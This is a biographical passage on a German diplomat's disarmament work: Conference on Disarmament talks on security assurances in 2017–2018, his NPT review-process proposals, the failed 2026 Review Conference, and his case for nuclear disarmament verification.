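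Negative security assurances are promises by nuclear-armed states not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Several nuclear powers have made such promises, but mostly as unilateral statements with exceptions. Many countries without nuclear weapons want these promises in a binding treaty.

In February 2017 the Conference on Disarmament set up a working group on the "way ahead" to look for common ground on a programme of work. Htin Lynn, Myanmar's ambassador, chaired it, and Biontino was one of his three "friends of the chair". Biontino co-facilitated three meetings on fissile material, on 20, 22 and 23 June, and three on security assurances, from 28 to 30 June. The Conference's *Final Report of the Working Group on the "Way Ahead"* (2017) lists these dates.

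The CD adopted that report on 29 August, but it contains little beyond the mandate and timetable. The chair and his friends described the discussions in separate reports, written "in their personal capacity". Biontino's two reports, which did not need the members' agreement, came out together in mid-September as CD/2105. The Conference on Disarmament (2017) told the General Assembly that it had again failed to agree on a programme of work.

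The Assembly was meanwhile working on fissile material without waiting for the CD, through an expert group that could not negotiate a treaty either. It created the group in December 2016 to recommend elements of a future treaty, and the group held its first session from 31 July to 11 August 2017, according to UN Geneva's *High-Level Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Expert Preparatory Group* (2017).

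Biontino also discussed security assurances outside the CD. His mission and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a training and research foundation, held discussions on them in Geneva on 19 September 2017, in New York on 5 October and in Geneva again on 14 March 2018. His profile describes such events as "track 1.5", meaning that officials and outside experts talk informally without committing their governments. He organised similar events on autonomous weapons, nuclear risk reduction, outer space and the use of explosive weapons in towns.

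He opened a fourth event on 24 April 2018, during the NPT preparatory committee. Marc Finaud of the GCSP presented a report there on the earlier three. GCSP's *New report on non-attack of non-nuclear weapon states* (2018) says that differences remained, including among the nuclear powers, but that participants generally thought the subject deserved more work and wanted some nuclear doctrines clarified. Finaud and John Borrie, of the UN's disarmament research institute, then wrote a paper mapping existing assurances, and Finaud presented it to the CD's body on the subject that year.

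That body was one of five the CD had created on 16 February 2018. Germany coordinated only the fourth, on security assurances, so Biontino's work on the FMCT seems to have been limited to the three meetings of June 2017.

Trouble began when the rotating presidency passed to Syria at the end of May. The new president, Hussam Edin Aala, invited the five coordinators to a meeting on 4 June, but those from Germany and the Netherlands stayed away. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final record of the one thousand four hundred and fifty-ninth plenary meeting* (2018) records the next day's debate. Pakistan said that coordinators who were uncomfortable with one of the year's presidents should not have volunteered. Pilz, Biontino's deputy, replied that Germany saw "no need for consultations at the current juncture" and spent most of his speech condemning Syria's use of chemical weapons. Biontino's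 absence was probably part of the protest, since every EU member sent someone below the rank of ambassador that day.

The legal dispute was over a phrase in the February decision, under which the CD would appoint the coordinators "under the guidance of the President". The Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland said that the President's guidance covered only the appointments, which had already been made. Egypt, which had helped to draft the decision, disagreed and asked how a president could prepare a programme of work without hearing from the coordinators. The Western reading of the phrase is defensible, but Pilz's speech makes it hard to believe that Germany would have refused the same invitation from a country such as Switzerland.

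Biontino left at the end of June, two months before the fourth body's report reached members on 31 August. On 5 September the CD adopted the other four bodies' reports, but India blocked the fourth body's report because the text described the NPT as the most appropriate place to negotiate security assurances. India, which has never joined the NPT, wanted the text to include its view that the CD was the right forum. According to UN Geneva's summary of a later meeting, India complained that it had tried to reach the coordinator and that its comments had been ignored. Germany answered that nobody had objected before the text went to the president, and that it was now too late to change it.

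Like India, Mexico said its suggestions had gone unanswered, and Russia said it had never agreed to the text, as UN Geneva recorded on 5 September. But Russia let the Dutch-led body's report pass despite making the same complaint about it. The sentence about the NPT was the real obstacle, because the United States defended the treaty's primacy and would not reopen the text. Pakistan, which was ready to accept the report, blamed "procedural glitches, miscommunications and inflexibility" for the loss of a minor amendment.

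The fourth report therefore failed, and the CD closed its session on 14 September with a procedural report to the General Assembly, according to UN Geneva's *Conference on Disarmament Closes Its 2018 Session* (2018). A draft General Assembly resolution that autumn noted with appreciation the work of all five bodies and the adoption of four reports.

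## Writing on nuclear disarmament after retirement

Biontino left Geneva in June 2018. His European Leadership Network profile lists him as retired and gives the ambassadorship as his most recent post, so he probably retired then or soon afterwards. No later official or advisory post is on record. All his known writing since then is about nuclear weapons and was published through the network.

### His part in the European Leadership Network

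The European Leadership Network is a London-based non-governmental organisation of more than 300 past, present and future European leaders. Biontino belongs to its senior branch, whose members come from politics, the armed forces, diplomacy, business and civil society. According to the network's *Senior Network*, they hold different political opinions but all support dialogue. In March 2025, the network suspended the branch's Russian members who lived in Russia because the authorities there had declared the network's activities undesirable.

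Biontino's contributions belong mostly to a project on protecting the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the network launched in August 2022 with support from Norway's foreign ministry. *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (Kobieracki, Biontino and colleagues, 2023), the project's first collection of commentaries, includes remarks that Adam Kobieracki, a former Polish diplomat, made at the launch. Kobieracki thought retired arms controllers could give their successors only limited help, because they could pass on how to negotiate but younger people would have to supply the substance. Biontino's articles on the NPT fit that description, since they are mainly about procedure.

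He published three commentaries, one in July 2023 and two in 2024. The project's third collection (Neri, Biontino and colleagues, 2025) also lists him as an author. His contribution is probably a reprint, since the first collection reprinted his 2023 commentary. His profile lists no article on autonomous weapons, and no later talk or interview seems to be on record.

### Proposals for the NPT in 2023 and 2024

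The NPT's 2022 Review Conference failed when Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. It was the second failure in a row, after 2015. The members did agree to set up a working group on improving the review process, and the network wrote a paper for it, *Strengthening the eleventh NPT Review Cycle* (Biontino, Csuday and colleagues, 2023). Biontino and Olamide Samuel, another participant in the project, wrote the first draft. Biontino then summarised the paper under his own name in the European Leadership Network's *How to enhance the eleventh NPT review cycle* (2023).

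The paper is about continuity between preparatory committees. Each committee has a different chair, and the chairs had done little to coordinate with each other or with the conference president. The paper proposed that they form a bureau to plan the whole cycle and receive complaints, for instance about treaty violations. Each committee would concentrate on a few topics, spend less time on set speeches, and hand a "rolling text" to the next. The nuclear powers would use a common template to report what they had done to disarm and what they planned to do, and the other members would discuss those reports with them. A small support unit would help the chairs. The paper presents its proposals as a "menu of options". Governments and research centres had already suggested most of them, so its contribution was largely to select and organise them.

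The working group nearly agreed on a set of recommendations that summer. Cronberg, Hajnozci and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Steps to reinforce the NPT*, report that its chair, Jarmo Viinanen, had almost universal support until China, Russia and Iran blocked his draft. At the preparatory committee that followed, Iran objected even to the chair's factual summary becoming a working paper. No chair of a preparatory committee had met with such a refusal before, according to VCDNP's *The 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee and the Working Group*. (VCDNP is a research centre in Vienna.)

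Biontino's next commentary, the European Leadership Network's *Preparing for the 2026 Review Conference* (2024), was gloomier. He wrote that the review cycle was "in grave danger of becoming altogether dysfunctional". The nuclear powers were modernising their arsenals, and some were expanding them, so real progress on disarmament seemed out of reach. Great-power rivalry, nuclear threats, North Korea, Iran and the unfulfilled plan for a Middle East without nuclear weapons would probably overshadow the talks. Members also had to decide how the NPT should relate to the campaign for a complete ban. He expected the 2026 conference to be compromised well in advance if they carried on as usual. Much of the argument had appeared the previous November in the network's *Pragmatic steps forward* (2023), some of it in nearly the same words, so it probably reflects the project's discussions as well as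 his own views.

Biontino also objected that members had lost the entire text in 2015 and 2022 because a few governments rejected particular passages. The rules allow a vote once every effort at consensus has failed, but members have never used that provision because it is so sensitive. He proposed that the chair or president instead write a document showing which passages everyone accepted and where disagreement remained. Footnotes or national declarations attached to a final document could serve the same purpose.

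The president would present this document soon after the opening debate and try to win consensus for it in private consultations. If that failed, the president would ask as many states as possible to align themselves with it. Each preparatory committee's chair would build on the previous chair's document. Biontino had worked in a similar way on autonomous weapons, reporting on the discussions under his own responsibility.

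His other steps concerned preparation:

- Members should discuss the hardest subjects in informal venues, such as regional or thematic conferences organised by the UN's disarmament office with research institutes. He listed disarmament commitments, nuclear risk reduction, security assurances and the safety of nuclear plants in wartime, among others.
- Chairs and presidents should consult more with regional groups and with coalitions such as the New Agenda Coalition, online or in person.
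- Each should assemble a balanced group of "friends", including people who had chaired earlier meetings, to help find wording and preserve experience from one cycle to the next.

None of this needed a change in the rules, only what he called "decisive action" by the person in the chair.

The preparatory committee that met in Geneva from 22 July to 2 August 2024 was an early test of one part of the plan. It ended with a summary that its chair issued as a personal paper. The United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) states that it is "not agreed language". The chair got further than the one in 2023, but a summary that had not been agreed gave the next committee little to build on.

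### The 2026 Review Conference

The members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, did much of what Biontino had recommended, though nothing suggests that he got the ideas from Biontino. Viet told Kimball and Giacomo (2026), in *Conference Chief Seeks to Rebuild NPT Credibility*, that before the conference he had held regional consultations in Hanoi, Addis Ababa, Amman and Panama City, and visited capitals. *Vietnam chairs consultations in preparation for 11th NPT Review Conference*, in the People's Army Newspaper, reports that he also chaired a preparatory event organised by the UN's disarmament office and the European Union. He planned to circulate a draft in the middle of the second week, leaving more than two weeks to negotiate. He said he had learned to do this from earlier conferences.

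He turned down the idea of a group of friends. "Now, to me, everyone is a friend," he said, explaining that any smaller group would exclude somebody. In his consultations he had heard complaints that past conferences had left some delegations out. Biontino wanted a balanced group, but even that would exclude most of the treaty's 191 members, so it would not fully answer the complaint.

Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, credits the early draft and Viet's calm manner with bringing the members "remarkably close" to an agreement few had expected. But the text shrank from 13 pages to eight as Viet looked for wording that everyone could accept. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments. A paragraph on North Korea was also dropped, apparently because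 Russia objected.

The last dispute was over a line saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Viet concluded there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. This was the third failure in a row, which had never happened before.

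On the final day the United States tried to save part of the draft by moving the paragraphs on the review process into a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China did not, and the proposal failed, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records. China's delegate said that members could not pick out one part of a package. This is a serious problem for Biontino's idea of saving the agreed passages, because governments often accept one paragraph in return for another and may no longer accept it once the rest of the deal has gone. His version requires less than the American one did, since a president could publish a document without anyone adopting it, but that document could record agreement that no longer exists.

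Viet did not ask states to align themselves with his text after consensus failed, so that part of the plan remains untried. It would have suited him badly, because he said he had held the draft back to preserve his neutrality, and a president who collects supporters for a text puts public pressure on those who refuse. It is also unclear how many states would have signed up, because the final cuts had left many of the treaty's usual supporters indifferent, in Elbahtimy's account. An earlier, stronger draft might have attracted more of them but fewer nuclear powers. In 2016 Biontino had read out the case against negotiating a nuclear ban without those powers. A president's summary creates no obligations, so Biontino was not contradicting himself, but the summary would also have the weakness of leaving out the states that own the weapons.

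Cronberg and colleagues, from his own network, raised the broader objection in 2023 that "procedural reforms cannot fix political differences", though they still thought such reforms could improve the odds. The 2026 conference supports both points. Menton (2026), in *Europe Should Not Let Nuclear Nonproliferation Die*, praised Viet's handling of the meeting and attributed its failure to Iran and other causes, including the reversal of progress on disarmament. Biontino had acknowledged in 2024 that the divisions were about substance, and proposed looking for a realistic idea of success "beyond a final outcome document adopted by consensus".

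Viet disagreed before the conference began, arguing that the members needed such a document and that the treaty could lose its credibility after a third failure. Elbahtimy calls the opposite view "self-soothing", because a treaty depends on its members' continued political support as well as on its legal text. This is probably the better argument, since a president's summary can preserve useful work but cannot show that the nuclear powers still accept their obligations under the treaty.

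The failed draft would have provided for discussion of the nuclear powers' national reports, a weaker version of what Biontino and Samuel had drafted in 2023. The next preparatory committee meets in 2028 and the next review conference in 2031. The steps Biontino proposed in 2024 need no decision by the members, so any of the coming chairs could still try them.

### Verification and the UN expert group

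In December 2024, the European Leadership Network published Biontino's other commentary of that year, *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* (2024). That autumn, the General Assembly's disarmament committee had asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views on a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification. Brazil and Norway had proposed the request in the United Nations' *Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024).

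Verification here means using collected data to judge whether a state is keeping a disarmament agreement. Biontino argued that states that rely on nuclear weapons for their security will not give them up for good unless they can be sure that others are doing the same and cannot easily reverse it. They need a system that detects a militarily significant violation in time for them to respond, and preferably to deny the violator any benefit. He thought they could not be expected to keep disarming without such a system, so work on verification should begin before there is a treaty.

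He wanted the verification system to cover a weapon's whole life, from the production of its material through testing, assembly and storage to dismantlement and the handling of the leftover material. Whether it should also cover missiles and command systems was still undecided. Inspections would have to become more intrusive as arsenals approached zero, because a few hidden warheads would matter far more if no other state had any than they do among states with thousands. Somebody would also have to judge the evidence and decide on the consequences of a violation, so he considered verification a political subject as much as a technical one. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification had explored the technical side since 2014, and two UN groups of governmental experts had reported on verification in 2019 and 2023.

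Biontino also made the larger claim that verification could help re-establish "strategic trust", including among the nuclear powers themselves, and so prepare the way for agreements. He gave less support for this claim. Inspectors create trust when they confirm that a state has kept its promises, but experts studying how inspections might work have no promises to check. Relations between the nuclear powers had worsened despite ten years of such studies.

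One of the two objections he discussed is that detailed work on verification distracts from disarmament, which the nuclear powers are failing to pursue. He replied that progress requires verification, so it is appropriate to work on it in the meantime. His reply shows that this work will be useful if the nuclear powers decide to disarm, but it doesn't rule out that some of them support the work because it postpones that decision.

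The other objection is that nobody can design verification in detail before knowing what a treaty will require. Biontino did not answer it separately, and partly conceded it by writing that the methods depend on the scope of the agreement. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) offers a better reply, warning that future negotiators may lack the necessary skills if talks remain stalled. On that view, the work is worth doing because it trains people, even if the eventual treaty needs a different design. The centre also agrees with Biontino that verification requires diplomatic as well as technical expertise.

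After the consultations, Brazil and Norway submitted a resolution in October 2025 to establish the group. Norway presented verification work as a platform for "confidence-building", much as Biontino had. The disarmament committee approved the resolution by 170 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

The final draft at the 2026 Review Conference still referred to verification but no longer included earlier language on no first use, the modernisation of arsenals or a successor to the expired American-Russian arms treaty. Biontino could fairly take this as a sign that verification is common ground. Those who call it a distraction could point out that it was also among the subjects that committed the nuclear powers to least.
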